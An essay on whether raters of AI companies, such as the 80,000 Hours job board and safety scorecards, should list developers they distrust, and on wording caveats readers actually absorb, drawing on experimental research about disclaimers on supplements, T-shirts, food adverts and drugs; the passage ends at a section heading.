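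Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, liked the idea of different sections but distrusted the motive. Readers can easily understand a list of the best jobs, but if the publisher also leaves out jobs that would embarrass it, they can't tell why a given job is missing. Habryka wanted 80,000 Hours to act like a rating agency, which is useful only if it can publish bad ratings. The proposed text compared safety work at OpenAI to joining a tobacco company in the hope of making it less harmful, and advised against every job there outside safety and security.

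Cotton-Barratt accepted a more hedged form of the tobacco comparison but worried that if 80,000 Hours told applicants to treat OpenAI as hostile territory, OpenAI might reasonably treat applicants from 80,000 Hours as hostile too. Habryka thought the job board should say what it believed and accept any retaliation.

### What the board does now

80,000 Hours still lists OpenAI jobs on its job board but has narrowed which ones it includes. In 2026 it listed about 30 OpenAI vacancies, all in safety, policy or security. Barnes, in *All of Conor Barnes 🔶's Comments + Replies*, gives the current rules: no jobs at the leading AI companies that make models more capable, no jobs that seem harmful on balance, and no jobs that a person would have to do badly in order to do good.

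80,000 Hours has made its position on endorsement clearer. It now says in its FAQ that a listing endorses the role and not the organisation, and that it may not think the organisation's mission is good. It also says that staff normally spend less than a minute on each vacancy from a familiar employer, which is surprisingly little given that it advertises the jobs as "handpicked" on the board's front page, *Jobs*.

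The front page also has a filter that shows only "highlighted" roles and another that hides career-development roles. These partly provide the two sections that people asked for, but they sort jobs, and the dispute was mainly about employers.

How much of the warning visitors see depends on which page of the 80,000 Hours site they read. The strong version is on the page about OpenAI. The list of organisations describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the same words, as frontier companies "with teams working on alignment, policy, and security". A label beside each vacancy count usefully shows that the vacancies cover only safety, policy and security, but a visitor comparing the three companies there would not learn that 80,000 Hours advises against nearly all other work at OpenAI.

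Job boards also copy vacancies from one another. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, which takes most of its entries from 80,000 Hours and one other board, describes an OpenAI safety research job as "Direct high impact on an important cause". Wherever the entry came from, that description is more generous than any 80,000 Hours gives to work at OpenAI on its own page.

The board has also become more selective. *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced in July that 80,000 Hours would stop posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because it thinks work on advanced AI now matters far more. The board now leaves out senior jobs at charities that hardly anyone thinks harmful, but includes jobs at OpenAI, which it warns people about. This is consistent if the only test is how much good the right person could do in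 the job. But stricter selection also makes each listing a stronger endorsement, so the OpenAI caveat has more to undo than it did in 2024.

### The case for leaving a developer out

A publisher lends its reputation to everything it lists. Cotton-Barratt described 80,000 Hours as spending its reputation on the employers it listed, and at least one commenter already thought less of its judgement because OpenAI and Meta had been on its job board. A rater that leaves out a developer it distrusts reserves its reputation for the developers it does list.

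Exclusion is also easier to understand than a caveat. The July 2026 announcement is a good example of how to do it. 80,000 Hours accepted that its bar would hide some people's best option, but argued that its audience would then know which options it thought were best. It gave its reasons, admitted it could be wrong, and linked to three other boards that cover the missing jobs. It also had data on who would lose out. About 88% of its users had clicked only or mostly on AI-related jobs since its previous change of focus.

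Finally, a listing can bring a company recruits as well as a better reputation. Raemon objected to giving OpenAI free marketing and free recruits, and once someone has joined, a caveat on the listing can't reverse that. This argument is much stronger for a job board than for a scorecard. A company at the top of a safety index may attract applicants, but one with an F gains very little from being listed.

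### The case for keeping it on the list

When a rater removes a developer, readers lose more information the less they already know about it. The loss is small for OpenAI but could be large for a company like Z.ai, which many Western buyers have never looked into. A listing is also less likely to change the minds of people who already have a firm opinion of OpenAI, which is why Kaufman saw little harm as well as little value in listing it.

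Readers can also misinterpret a developer's absence. 80,000 Hours asks readers of its job board to treat a listing as a good sign and an absence as neutral, which is about right for most employers. Suppose the board lists 2% of the world's promising jobs and 0.1% of the rest. A listing then multiplies the odds that a job is promising by 20, while an absence lowers them by only about 2%. OpenAI is an exception, because 80,000 Hours deliberately omits most OpenAI jobs, so an absence is a bad sign. AI ratings are more like the OpenAI case, because they cover a handful of companies that many readers know by name, and someone will notice if one is missing and guess why.

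When a job board removes listings without explanation, readers have to guess why. After reading news about Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, the board's manager once took down its vacancies without announcing the decision. Anyone who noticed might have concluded that Manifund had stopped hiring.

A rater might leave a developer out in the hope that it will behave better to get back on the list. Ben Millwood doubted that anyone at OpenAI would worry about a job board, and Raemon agreed that critics had no bargaining power. Raemon's aim was to stop the community from misleading itself. Raemon also tried to describe how OpenAI could regain good standing and found it difficult, because a company that has broken its promises can't win back trust by making new ones. Raemon would have reconsidered if Altman had left, but a job board could hardly make his departure a public condition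 for listing.

The case for leverage is stronger for scorecards, because they can keep a failing company in view. The argument for grading everyone is that a company with a worse grade than its rival has a reason to improve, and the earlier evidence that developers often respond to public evaluation gives this some support. The Future of Life Institute's scores are less encouraging so far. Of the eight companies graded in both the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, only Meta's score rose, by 0.22 points. The other seven scores fell, with xAI and DeepSeek each losing more than half a point. This doesn't refute the argument, since half a year is a short time and the scores might have been even lower without the index. But until someone shows that grading pressures companies to improve, a rater shouldn't use that pressure to justify including one.

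A scorecard has a stronger reason to keep companies that fail. If the institute dropped the three companies with an F, the lowest grade in the table would be a D-, and every remaining company would have been kept on safety grounds. Being listed would then become evidence that a company is sound. By removing the worst companies to avoid endorsing them, the institute would mildly endorse Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

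### How well a caveat has to work

Much of the disagreement comes down to a comparison that a rater can write out. Listing a developer helps some readers and misleads others, and a caveat reduces the number misled. If that number falls in proportion to the share undone, leaving the developer out is better when:

readers helped × gain to each < readers misled × (1 − share undone) × loss to each

In an invented example, a listing leads 5 people to jobs in which they do good and which they would otherwise have missed. It also leads 20 people into jobs they wouldn't have taken if they had understood the rater's real opinion. Each success does three times as much good as each mistake does harm, so the listing does 15 units of good and 20 of harm. Without a caveat, the rater should leave the developer out. A caveat that undoes a quarter of the false impression reduces the harm to 15, which makes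 the two options equal, and a more effective caveat makes listing the better choice.

Elizabeth argued that 5 is far too high an estimate of how many people benefit. If only one person benefits, the good falls to 3 units and the caveat has to undo 85% of the false impression, which would be hard for a sentence on a job card to do. A caveat can also deter people who would have benefited. If it deters one of the original 5, the good falls to 12 units and the caveat has to undo 40% of the false impression.

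A scorecard also helps readers who see a bad grade and go elsewhere. Suppose 10 people avoid a company because of its F and each gains one unit. The good rises from 15 units to 25, and the listing is worthwhile even without a caveat. This is the main reason to be careful about applying the 80,000 Hours dispute to AI ratings. The dispute applies best to ratings that can only be favorable, such as a list of recommended suppliers or a seal, and least well to scorecards that prominently show failing grades.

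### When to leave a developer out

The strongest reason to leave a developer out is that the format leaves no room for criticism. A list of "trusted" models can't include a distrusted one without contradicting its own title, and a caveat in small print doesn't remove the contradiction. If the rater can change the format to show bad results, it should usually do that before leaving a developer out.

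Leaving a developer out also makes sense if the rater isn't willing to print what it believes. Habryka and Cotton-Barratt could both have written an honest caveat about OpenAI in 2024, but the caveat on the board that July referred vaguely to news stories. If a rater's lawyers or funders will accept only a sentence like that, the rater is better off leaving the developer out, because readers will take the mild wording as its real opinion.

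The case for leaving a developer out is even stronger if being listed directly brings it staff, customers or money, and if readers can easily learn about it elsewhere. The case is weak for an obscure developer that no other rater covers, because an entry, even a heavily qualified one, may be the only independent information a buyer can find.

Some raters can exclude part of a developer, as 80,000 Hours does by posting only OpenAI's safety, policy and security jobs. An AI rater could similarly rate one model and decline to rate the company. Some approval would probably still spread to the company's other models, for the reason calebp gave.

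A rater that excludes a developer should announce the decision, give the reason, and name the evidence that would reverse it, as specifically as Barnes's test of a year without relevant safety research. It should apply the same rule to every developer. If it drops one company for misconduct and keeps another that behaved similarly, readers will draw a conclusion about the second company that the rater never intended, with no caveat to correct it.

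## Wording a caveat that readers take in

A rater that lists a developer it has doubts about needs a caveat that changes what readers think of that developer. For a written caveat to do this, readers have to notice it, understand it, believe it applies to that developer, and use it when they judge the developer. If 80% of the readers who reach each step complete it, only 41% of all readers complete all four.

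Researchers have tested written caveats on supplements, clothing, food adverts, dentists and medicines. None of these experiments used an AI rating, so their percentages won't carry over directly. But readers of a scorecard have to get through the same four steps, so it helps to know at which step each kind of wording failed.

### Noticing the caveat

The best-known failure is the disclaimer on American dietary supplements. A 1994 law lets makers claim that a supplement supports the heart, for example, if the label includes the sentence "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration". A second sentence adds that the product isn't meant to treat or prevent any disease. The Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but supplement makers are responsible for showing that their products are safe and work.

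*Health Affairs*, a health policy journal, published a review of 11 studies of this disclaimer. According to Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact*, people generally either missed it or said it didn't change their view. People's opinions hardly differed when researchers randomly showed them products with or without the disclaimer. Many still believed the FDA had evaluated a product after researchers showed them the disclaimer, so poor visibility can't fully explain why it has so little effect.

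The disclaimer may now become harder to notice. FDA rules require it on every panel of a label that has such a claim. In its *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer* (2025), the agency said it would not enforce this requirement and had rarely, if ever, done so. Makers must still print the disclaimer somewhere on the label and link it to each claim, for example with an asterisk. The trade association CRN (2026) has since petitioned the FDA to settle the matter in a final rule. A shopper may see "heart health*" on the front of a bottle and have to turn it round to read the disclaimer, much as a reader of the Future of Life Institute's index has to turn from page 2 to page 14.

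One experiment gives an idea of how well a qualification on the back of a label works. Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025), in *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, showed 2,239 American adults one of four fish oil labels. Of those who saw no health claim, 53.9% thought the product likely to reduce the risk of a heart attack. That rose to 62.5% among those who saw "supports heart health" on the front. It was 60.3% among those whose label had "may reduce risk of coronary heart disease" on the front and, in smaller type on the back, a sentence calling the research "supportive, but not conclusive".

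If the two front claims were equivalent, the share undone would be 0.26. But chance could easily produce a gap of 2.2 points, and for heart failure the qualified label persuaded slightly more people than the plain one. The front claims also differed in wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sentence on the back, though there is no sign that the sentence did much. Assadourian and colleagues didn't vary the FDA disclaimer, so their experiment can't show whether it works.

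In the fish oil study, the labels made no significant difference to people who already took the supplement. Among everyone else, the label "supports heart health" raised the share who believed fish oil reduces heart attack risk from 43.3% to 56.0%. If AI ratings work similarly, a caveat has to undo more implied endorsement for an unfamiliar developer than for a famous one.

### A tested version of "not endorsed"

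The nearest tested equivalent of "inclusion is not endorsement" comes from trademark law, where courts must decide whether a disclaimer stops shoppers from assuming that a famous organisation approves of a product. *Can Disclaimers of Affiliation Dispel Trademark Confusion?* (Beebe, Germano and Steckel, 2026) reports two experiments with 800 Americans. Participants imagined shopping for a T-shirt on their phones and saw a page from a fictitious seller, Nostalgia Brands, offering a shirt with an old University of Notre Dame logo. The researchers then asked who made the shirt and whether any other organisation was connected with it or had approved it.

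The fine print was a single line above the picture that read "Nostalgia Brands not affiliated with or sponsored by the University of Notre Dame". Some participants then had to confirm a fuller version by clicking a box or typing it out. Others saw only "NOTRE DAME LOGO USED WITHOUT PERMISSION", in bold capitals highlighted in yellow.

| What shoppers saw | Linked the shirt to the university, first experiment | Second experiment |
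|---|---|---|
| No disclaimer | 71% | 73% |
| Fine print | 29% | 28% |
| Bold, highlighted line | not tested | 36% |
| Fine print, then a box to click | not tested | 9% |
| Fine print, then a sentence to type | 8% | 3% |

Assuming that nobody would have mentioned Notre Dame without its logo on the shirt, the fine print had a share undone of about 0.6 in both experiments, and the click box raised this to 0.88. The fine print did much better than the supplement disclaimer, most likely because it answered the exact question the researchers later asked, by stating that Notre Dame didn't sponsor the shirt. People who read that the FDA hasn't evaluated a statement still have to decide what this means for the pills.

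The bold line did no better than the fine print, so its capitals and yellow highlighting didn't make up for its vaguer wording. It may have done worse, because it left the relationship between the seller and the university unclear, but the 8-point gap could be chance.

These figures probably overstate how well all the disclaimers work. The researchers paid people to look at the page, questioned them straight afterwards, and left out those who failed an attention check, although including them made little difference. Beebe and colleagues also warn that if every website used click boxes, shoppers might start clicking them without reading. A rater could hardly make people click a box before seeing a public scorecard, but it could require a click before they download its data or press materials.

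The experiments measured whether people believed there was a connection or approval, not whether they thought the shirt was good. A line like Nostalgia Brands' fine print should therefore correct the belief about approval fairly well, but a rater needs different wording to correct the belief that a developer is safe.

### Understanding the words

The fullest evidence on wording comes from a copy test, an experiment that shows people different versions of an advert and measures what each one conveys. Murphy, Hoppock and Rusk (1998), in *Generic Copy Test of Food Health Claims in Advertising*, tested 29 adverts on about 1,700 shoppers in 12 cities for the FTC. Some of the adverts promoted a soup that was high in fibre but also in sodium, or a cheese that was high in calcium but also in saturated fat. The researchers tried four ways of disclosing the drawback:

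- They gave the amount per serving in grams or milligrams. This didn't improve understanding overall, because almost as many people took the number to mean "low" as took it to mean "high".
- They added the percentage of the recommended daily amount. Now the most common conclusion, drawn by about 40% of people, was that the food was low or somewhat low in sodium or fat.
- They kept the numbers and added a warning that diets high in sodium or saturated fat increase the risk of disease. Almost half the readers apparently took the warning as praise for the product.
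- They dropped the numbers, described the food as high in sodium or saturated fat, and then gave the warning. About 85% of readers now rated the cheese as high or somewhat high in saturated fat, and about two-thirds rated the soup as high or somewhat high in sodium.

The warning about disease backfired when readers had to work out from a number whether it applied to the product. It worked when the advert included a plain statement that it applied. The researchers tested the plain version in a follow-up, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

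Plain wording also didn't make people overlook the foods' benefits. Those who saw it mentioned the soup's fibre or the cheese's calcium about as often as everyone else. A caveat on a rating likewise needs to leave readers aware of the strengths the rating reports.

AI scorecards contain many numbers that readers could misread, as they might milligrams of sodium on a food label. Someone could take Anthropic's 34% in SaferAI's scorecard as either an excellent score or a failing one. A caveat that adds another number, such as a margin of error, could well make this worse. This is an inference from food labels on soup and cheese, and it may not apply to readers who work with benchmarks every day.

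Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, argue that negative sentences are hard to understand. They cite a test of corrective messages for two painkillers in which only 24% of the interpretations people chose were correct. Negatives may contribute to misunderstanding, but most people understood "not affiliated with or sponsored by" in the T-shirt experiments. A rater can use "not" if the sentence is short and readers can tell at once what it rules out.

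### Believing that it applies here

Readers may understand a caveat and still dismiss it as boilerplate. The *Health Affairs* reviewers found that many people regarded the supplement disclaimer as "a mandatory statement of liability protection", the trade magazine MM+M reported. Their view was reasonable, since the same disclaimer appears on good and bad supplements.

Green and Armstrong describe experiments in which Mason, Scammon and Fang compared the FDA disclaimer with a specific warning. The researchers told some supplement users that taking too much of a new energy product could cause high blood pressure, a heart attack or a stroke. Compared with people who saw no warning, these users thought the product was less safe. The disclaimer did not affect how safe people thought it was. A second experiment, with 199 people and a diet supplement, had the same result, except that the disclaimer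 improved the product's image among people who used supplements.

The warning in the energy supplement experiment made the product seem more effective as well as less safe, presumably because people expect strong products to be risky. A caveat that a model could help to build weapons might similarly make the model more attractive to a buyer who wants a capable one. Nobody has tested this on AI ratings, but raters could easily check by asking readers how capable the model seems as well as how safe.

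Readers can take a caveat that is true of a whole class to be about the particular case in front of them. In 2011 Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two doctors who studied how to explain medical evidence, published a randomised trial with 2,944 American adults. Many participants already took FDA approval as a strong endorsement. Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* reports that 39% thought the FDA approved only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% thought it approved only drugs without serious side effects.

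The participants then chose between two heartburn drugs with the same known benefits and harms. The only difference was that one was newly approved and the other had been on the market for eight years. Without an explanation, 66% chose the new drug. Other participants read a short explanation, which Schwartz and Woloshin reproduce in *Communicating uncertainty about benefits and harms of pharmaceutical products*. It gave the new drug's name and year of approval and said that, as with all new drugs, "rare but serious drug side effects may emerge" once more people take it. Of those who read an explanation, 47% chose the new drug.

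The explanation removed the preference for the new drug and left people about evenly split. Its first sentence showed readers why the second, a general statement about new drugs, applied to this one. This is an interpretation, because the trial didn't test the second sentence by itself.

Schwartz and Woloshin also asked people to choose between two cholesterol drugs. One reduced heart attacks, and the other had only been shown to lower cholesterol. An explanation that lower cholesterol doesn't always lead to better health raised the share choosing the first drug from 59% to 71%. Ratings of written safety policies need a similar explanation that a better policy doesn't always lead to safer practice.

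For both pairs of drugs, some participants also got advice, such as to ask for a drug with a longer track record. Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011) reports that the advice made no difference to their choices. Raters can probably leave out instructions like "readers should consult other sources" and use the space to explain the reason for the caveat.

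Readers in the trial had an easy choice, with two options, one relevant difference between them and no money or health at stake. The explanation also had less effect when a doctor's opinion was involved. If their doctor recommended the drug that only lowered cholesterol, 58% of those who had read the explanation said they would request the other drug, compared with 49% of those who hadn't.

### Using it in the judgement

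Murphy and colleagues tested how strong a caveat has to be before readers respond to it, using adverts for vitamins that supposedly reduced the risk of cancer. When people read that this was a proven fact, 27% thought scientists were "very sure" of it. When they read that scientists couldn't be certain until they had done longer-term research, the share fell to 12%, but the average rating of certainty didn't fall significantly. When they read that some recent studies had found no benefit and that it was too early to tell, the average fell by about a full point on a five-point scale, and only one person still thought scientists were very sure.

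Careful people write caveats like the mild version by habit. Readers learn little from "More research is needed" because it is true of nearly everything. Readers of the strong version learned about something that had happened.

In one advert, the researchers also said that high doses of an antioxidant may have increased cancer among smokers. People were no less certain about the science than with the strong version, but they were significantly less interested in buying the vitamins. Telling readers about a possible harm may therefore affect what they do even when it doesn't change what they believe about the evidence.

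In the same copy test, caveats failed to correct one misreading, and that failure should worry AI raters most. An advert for sliced turkey truthfully claimed that the turkey had less than half the sodium of other leading brands. About 40% of readers wrongly rated it as low in sodium. The researchers tried two verbal advisories, one of which explicitly said that the turkey was not a low-sodium food, but neither had a significant effect.

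Many readers evidently don't separate "lower" from "low", even when shown the difference. "Safer than its rivals" and "safe" are probably just as easy to confuse. Murphy and colleagues suggest that people struggle to combine good and bad news about the same nutrient. The soup advert gave readers good news about one nutrient, fibre, and bad news about another, sodium. A safety ranking is closer to the same-nutrient case, because both the praise and the caveat are about safety.

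Readers also need to know whether a caveat reflects a suspected problem. Schwartz and Woloshin give the example of Belviq, a weight-loss drug. The FDA required its maker to run a long trial because of concerns that the drug might increase heart disease. But the label stated only that its effect on heart disease "has not been established", which a reader could take to mean that nobody had yet confirmed a benefit. A scorecard that reports "limited evidence on internal safeguards" has the same problem, because readers can't tell whether the rater is worried or just lacks documents.

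### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Some caveats concern the rater, such as a note that a developer paid for an evaluation. Research on doctors suggests that such disclosures can backfire. The editors of *PLoS Medicine*, in *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (2012), raised concerns about evidence that disclosure worsens bias. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* describes two ways this could happen. Advisers who expect their audience to discount what they say may exaggerate to compensate. Those who have disclosed a conflict may also feel they have done their duty and are free to be less careful.

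Green and Armstrong summarise two experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in which 1,704 people played patients. Those who learned of a doctor's conflict of interest trusted the doctor less and were less inclined to accept the recommended treatment, but they also worried that refusing it would look like an accusation of bias. That worry could lead a real patient to accept advice they distrust.

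Someone reading a scorecard at home doesn't have to face the rater, so social pressure should matter much less. The caveat's effect on the rater seems a more serious risk, because a team that knows "inclusion is not endorsement" will appear under the table may feel freer to praise a developer. Finalizing the grades and the summary before anyone drafts the caveat would be an easy and sensible precaution, though it is untested.

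### The case that disclaimers never help

Green and Armstrong would regard most efforts to word caveats better as wasted. They found 18 experimental studies relevant to disclaimers and similar messages that governments require. By their count, the messages increased confusion in all 18, and were useless or harmful in all 15 that measured perceptions, attitudes or decisions.

Green and Armstrong also ran an experiment for a court case against a disclaimer that Florida imposed on dentists. Interviewers in shopping malls showed 317 people adverts for two dentists, one with credentials from the American Academy of Implant Dentistry and one with none, and asked which they would recommend to a friend who needed an implant. Without a disclaimer, 13% chose the dentist without credentials. That rose to 21% when the other dentist's advert included Florida's disclaimer, which said that neither the state's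 dental board nor the national dental association recognised the academy. With a version that Green and Armstrong rewrote to do less damage, it was 15%.

With only about 100 people in each group, the rise from 13% to 21% could be chance. People who could keep the advert with the disclaimer while they answered questions were more likely to agree that the academy was not a "bona fide credentialing organization" (57%, compared with 39% of those who had handed the advert back). Green and Armstrong count this as confusion, but the disclaimer had described the academy in almost those words, so these readers had arguably understood it rather well. The dentist without credentials looked better because only the dentist with them had to carry a disclaimer.

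An AI rater could make the same mistake if it printed "we could not verify this company's survey answers" beside the five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. The four that refused would get no such warning.

The count of 18 studies is weaker evidence against disclaimers than it looks. In one of the studies, Jacoby and Raskopf showed 1,471 people football jerseys with or without a label reading "Not authorized or sponsored by the N.F.L." According to Beebe and colleagues, the main result came from asking whether the maker *had to* get permission. About 58% answered yes without the label and 59% with it. Someone could believe the label and still think the maker should have asked for permission. The studies that Green and Armstrong describe also include one of the energy supplement warning, which did make people think the product was less safe.

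They also cite an analysis of 79 comparisons in which safety warnings increased compliance by an average of 15.7%, although a third of the comparisons showed no effect or a harmful one. *Unintended Consequences*, which reports an experiment on rebate disclosures, is more cautious. It concludes from earlier research that the effects of warnings and disclaimers depend on context and are hard to predict, but that some, such as product safety warnings, can work.

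Green and Armstrong oppose mandatory disclaimers on principle, as a restriction on free speech. In a comment published alongside their paper, Taylor and Capella rejected a general moratorium on required information. Green and Armstrong replied that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to compel speech. That dispute has little bearing on AI raters, who choose their own caveats. But Green and Armstrong are right that the people who write a disclaimer are poor judges of whether it works.

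### What separates the caveats that worked

The table compares eight of these caveats on three features. The classification is a judgement, because most of the experiments were not designed to isolate any of the features.

| Caveat | Names a specific fact about the case | States a possible harm | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA supplement disclaimer | No | No | Small print on the label | Little or no change |
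| Fish oil qualification | Yes | No | Back of the label | No clear change |
| Vitamins, more research needed | No | No | In the advert | No significant change |
| Vitamins, studies found no benefit | Yes | No | In the advert | Certainty fell by about one step in five |
| Soup and cheese, "high in" | Yes | Yes | In the advert | Two-thirds and 85% of readers got it right |
| New heartburn drug | Yes, its year of approval | Yes | With the choice | Share choosing it fell from 66% to 47% |
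| T-shirt fine print | Yes | No | Above the picture | Mistaken belief fell from 73% to 28% |
| Turkey, not low in sodium | Yes | No | In the advert | No significant change |

Both generic caveats failed, while four of the six specific ones worked, so a caveat seems to need a specific fact, but including one doesn't guarantee that it works. The best direct evidence comes from the study of vitamin adverts, which compared a vague qualification with a specific one for the same product, though the specific version was also more strongly worded.

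A caveat can work without stating a harm, as the T-shirt and stronger vitamin caveats did. Stating a harm may help mainly with decisions, as with the smokers' cancer risk. A rater whose readers are choosing a supplier or an employer should therefore state the harm.

The evidence that a caveat works better near the claim it qualifies is weaker than most advice on disclaimers suggests, because none of these experiments moved an identical caveat from one place to another. The caveats that worked were all close to their claims, while the fish oil qualification was on the back, but they also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of position. Until there is better evidence, it is still more reasonable to put a caveat near the rating than many pages away.

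### A scorecard caveat rewritten

Here is an invented caveat of a familiar kind:

> Scores reflect publicly available information and may not capture all relevant practices. Inclusion does not constitute endorsement.

It names no fact about any company, states no harm and leaves readers to guess which way to adjust. A version for the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, printed directly under the grades, could be:

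> We chose these nine companies mainly for the strength of their AI, not for their safety, and we do not endorse any of them. All nine, including top-ranked Anthropic, fall far short of adequate safety. We relied mostly on public documents and could not verify the companies' claims. A company could break its own safety rules in secret and keep its grade. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer our survey, so we know less about them.

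The opening sentence has the best support. Like the T-shirt fine print, it names the parties and denies the relationship. It also gives the selection rule, but no experiment has tested whether that helps.

Like the soup and cheese adverts, the sentence about Anthropic states the bad news in plain words. But it also has to overcome the turkey problem, because the reader has just seen Anthropic at the top. The turkey advisory could only say that the product was not low in sodium. The institute can make a stronger statement, because its reviewers think that even the best companies are far from safe enough. The first thing to test is whether that statement is strong enough for readers to distinguish "safest" from "safe".

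The two sentences about verification replace "may not capture all relevant practices" with a reason and a possible harm. Readers also learn from them that a good grade may be too generous. In the closest precedent, an explanation about cholesterol, Schwartz and Woloshin warned people that a measured result might not lead to the outcome that mattered to them.

The last sentence names companies, so the dentists' problem applies to it. A note such as "their grades may be too harsh" would reward the companies for refusing to answer. The version above mentions the refusal without suggesting that the grades are too harsh or too lenient, because the institute doesn't know whether the missing answers would have raised or lowered them.

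The rewrite is about five times as long as the original, so some readers will skip it. If the rater has room for only one sentence, it should keep the one about Anthropic, because believing that the winner is safe could do more harm than believing that the institute admires it.

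## Choosing between letter grades, rankings and minimum standards

A rater can also build a caveat into its scale. If it gives a C, anyone who quotes the grade also quotes the reservation. But this works only if readers understand a C as a reservation. The best evidence on whether they do comes from food labels, because American officials once tested letter grades for the science behind health claims.

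### Grading the science behind health claims

The FDA used to allow a health claim on food only if qualified experts largely agreed that the evidence supported it. In 1999 a federal appeals court faulted the agency for banning weaker claims without considering whether a disclaimer would stop them from misleading people. The FDA then adopted four levels of evidence, from A for claims that met the old standard to D for claims with very little support. It needed a way to show shoppers the level of each claim.

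Two of the agency's researchers tested four ways of doing this on 1,920 shoppers in five malls (Derby and Levy, 2005, *Effects of Strength of Science Disclaimers*). They made up labels for four foods and chose a claim for each level.

| Food | Claim | Level the evidence deserved |
|---|---|---|
| Orange juice | Calcium may reduce the risk of osteoporosis | A |
| Tuna | Omega-3 fatty acids may reduce the risk of heart disease | B |
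| Eggs | A diet high in selenium may reduce the risk of cancer | C |
| Spaghetti sauce | Lycopene may reduce the risk of certain cancers | D |

Two schemes used only words. One put a qualification after the claim, for example that the evidence was "limited and inconclusive", and the other put it before. The remaining two schemes graded the evidence from A (strongest) to D (weakest). One stated the grade in a sentence, and the other printed a box for each grade on the label and ticked the right one.

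Each shopper saw one food whose health claim carried a disclaimer and another food with no disclaimer. Some of the labels without a disclaimer also made no health claim. Derby and Levy could therefore measure how much a health claim alone raised shoppers' opinion of a food, and how much adding a disclaimer changed that opinion. These correspond to the effect of a listing and the effect of a caveat.

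They set three standards in advance:

- People should become less certain of the science as the stated evidence gets weaker.
- A disclaimer at the correct level should offset at least some of the certainty that the bare claim creates.
- The disclaimer should affect beliefs about the food's health benefits in the same direction as beliefs about the science.

The worded schemes didn't meet the basic standard of putting the levels in order. Shoppers' certainty showed no significant downward trend from B to D (p = 0.64 and 0.85, where researchers usually want a value below 0.05). With letter grades, certainty fell for both the sentence (p = 0.02) and the boxes (p = 0.002).

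But the grades didn't offset the claims. Shoppers who saw the tuna with its B or the eggs with their C were more certain of the science than shoppers who saw the same claim without a grade. Only the D on the spaghetti sauce reduced certainty. None of the grades significantly changed what people believed about the foods' health benefits, so the claims sold the products about as well with a grade as without one.

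The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. The FTC staff report *Assessing Consumer Perceptions of Health Claims* (2006) reviews this experiment and four others. Of the people who saw the sauce with its D in a sentence, 40% rated the certainty of the science at 5 or more out of 7, and 37% rated it at 3 or less. A rater who gives a company a D can't assume that nearly everyone will take it as a bad mark.

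Stronger wording can work better. When the FTC later added a box to its vitamin adverts saying that most studies had failed to find the benefit, only 5% of people thought scientists were sure of the benefit, compared with 58% when the advert called it proven. The failure of the worded schemes is therefore evidence against phrases like "promising but not conclusive", but much weaker evidence against words in general.

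### Why a C could look better than no grade

In the 2005 experiment, Derby and Levy left the best-supported claims ungraded instead of giving them an A, because under the FDA's rules such claims appear without any qualification. A shopper would have had to know those rules to realise that a missing grade meant the top grade. Someone who regards most claims on food as advertising could reasonably think that a B from the FDA was better than no grade.

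The scores fit this explanation. According to the FTC, shoppers gave the bare claims average certainty scores of 3.9 to 4.8 out of 7, far below what the FDA meant an A-level claim to convey.

Derby and Levy favoured a broader explanation, that shoppers see the disclaimer as part of the sales pitch, and that a mild one makes the seller look balanced and the claim more believable. This would help explain why briefing people worked so poorly. Some shoppers read a one-page summary of the science before they saw a label that mentioned only the nutrient. Even when the summary described major weaknesses in the evidence, they were no less certain of the science than people who had seen only the claim. Raters who rely on a methodology page to moderate what readers conclude from a grade may therefore find that it has little effect.

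The FDA added the missing A grade in a 2007 online experiment, the *Experimental Study of Qualified Health Claims*, in which 7,440 people each looked at one label for a food or supplement. The graded labels had the words "FDA says that the science behind this claim is", followed by a letter from A to D. The table shows how much each grade changed people's ratings, compared with the same claim without a grade. Two claims were at level A and two at level D, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

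| Grade | Strength of evidence, foods | Strength of evidence, supplements | Likely to prevent the disease, foods | Likely to prevent the disease, supplements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.48\*, +0.09 | +0.59, +1.05\* | +0.34, +0.33 | +1.21\*, +1.32\* |
| B | −0.23 | +0.52\* | +0.92\* | +0.54\* |
| C | −1.22\* | −1.13\* | +0.54\* | +0.37 |
| D | −2.22\*, −2.58\* | −1.62\*, −1.02\* | −0.29, −0.47\* | +0.31, +0.05 |

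The C and the D now clearly lowered people's opinion of the evidence. The B still didn't, and on supplements it raised it.

The results on disease prevention are more worrying. People who saw a food claim with a C grade thought the evidence was weaker than people who saw the claim alone, yet they thought the food was *more* likely to prevent the disease. For supplements, even a D did not reduce that belief, while the FDA's worded disclaimers at the same level lowered it by about 1.2 points. The grade put the FDA's name on the label, and shoppers may have taken the agency's attention as a good sign. This is a guess, because the experiment did not test the grade without the name.

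In three of four comparisons, people who saw an A rated the evidence significantly higher than people who saw a B, but the FDA still concluded that adding an A didn't consistently separate the two levels.

In hindsight, the A was unlikely to change how people read the B, because each person saw only one label and couldn't compare the two. A top grade helps readers interpret another product's grade only if they see both, as they would on a full scorecard but not in a job advert that says "graded C+ for safety".

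People can misjudge worded claims even when they see them together. In one of the studies in the FTC's review, the International Food Information Council showed people four claims side by side and asked them to rank the claims by certainty. Only 22% ranked them correctly, and a third put the weakest claim at the top. The council also tested letter grades that included an A. People could tell all four levels apart when they saw the grades in boxes, but when they read the grade in a sentence, they could only distinguish A or B from C or D. A rater who uses letters should print the whole scale and mark the developer's place on it.

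### Grades that spread to other judgements

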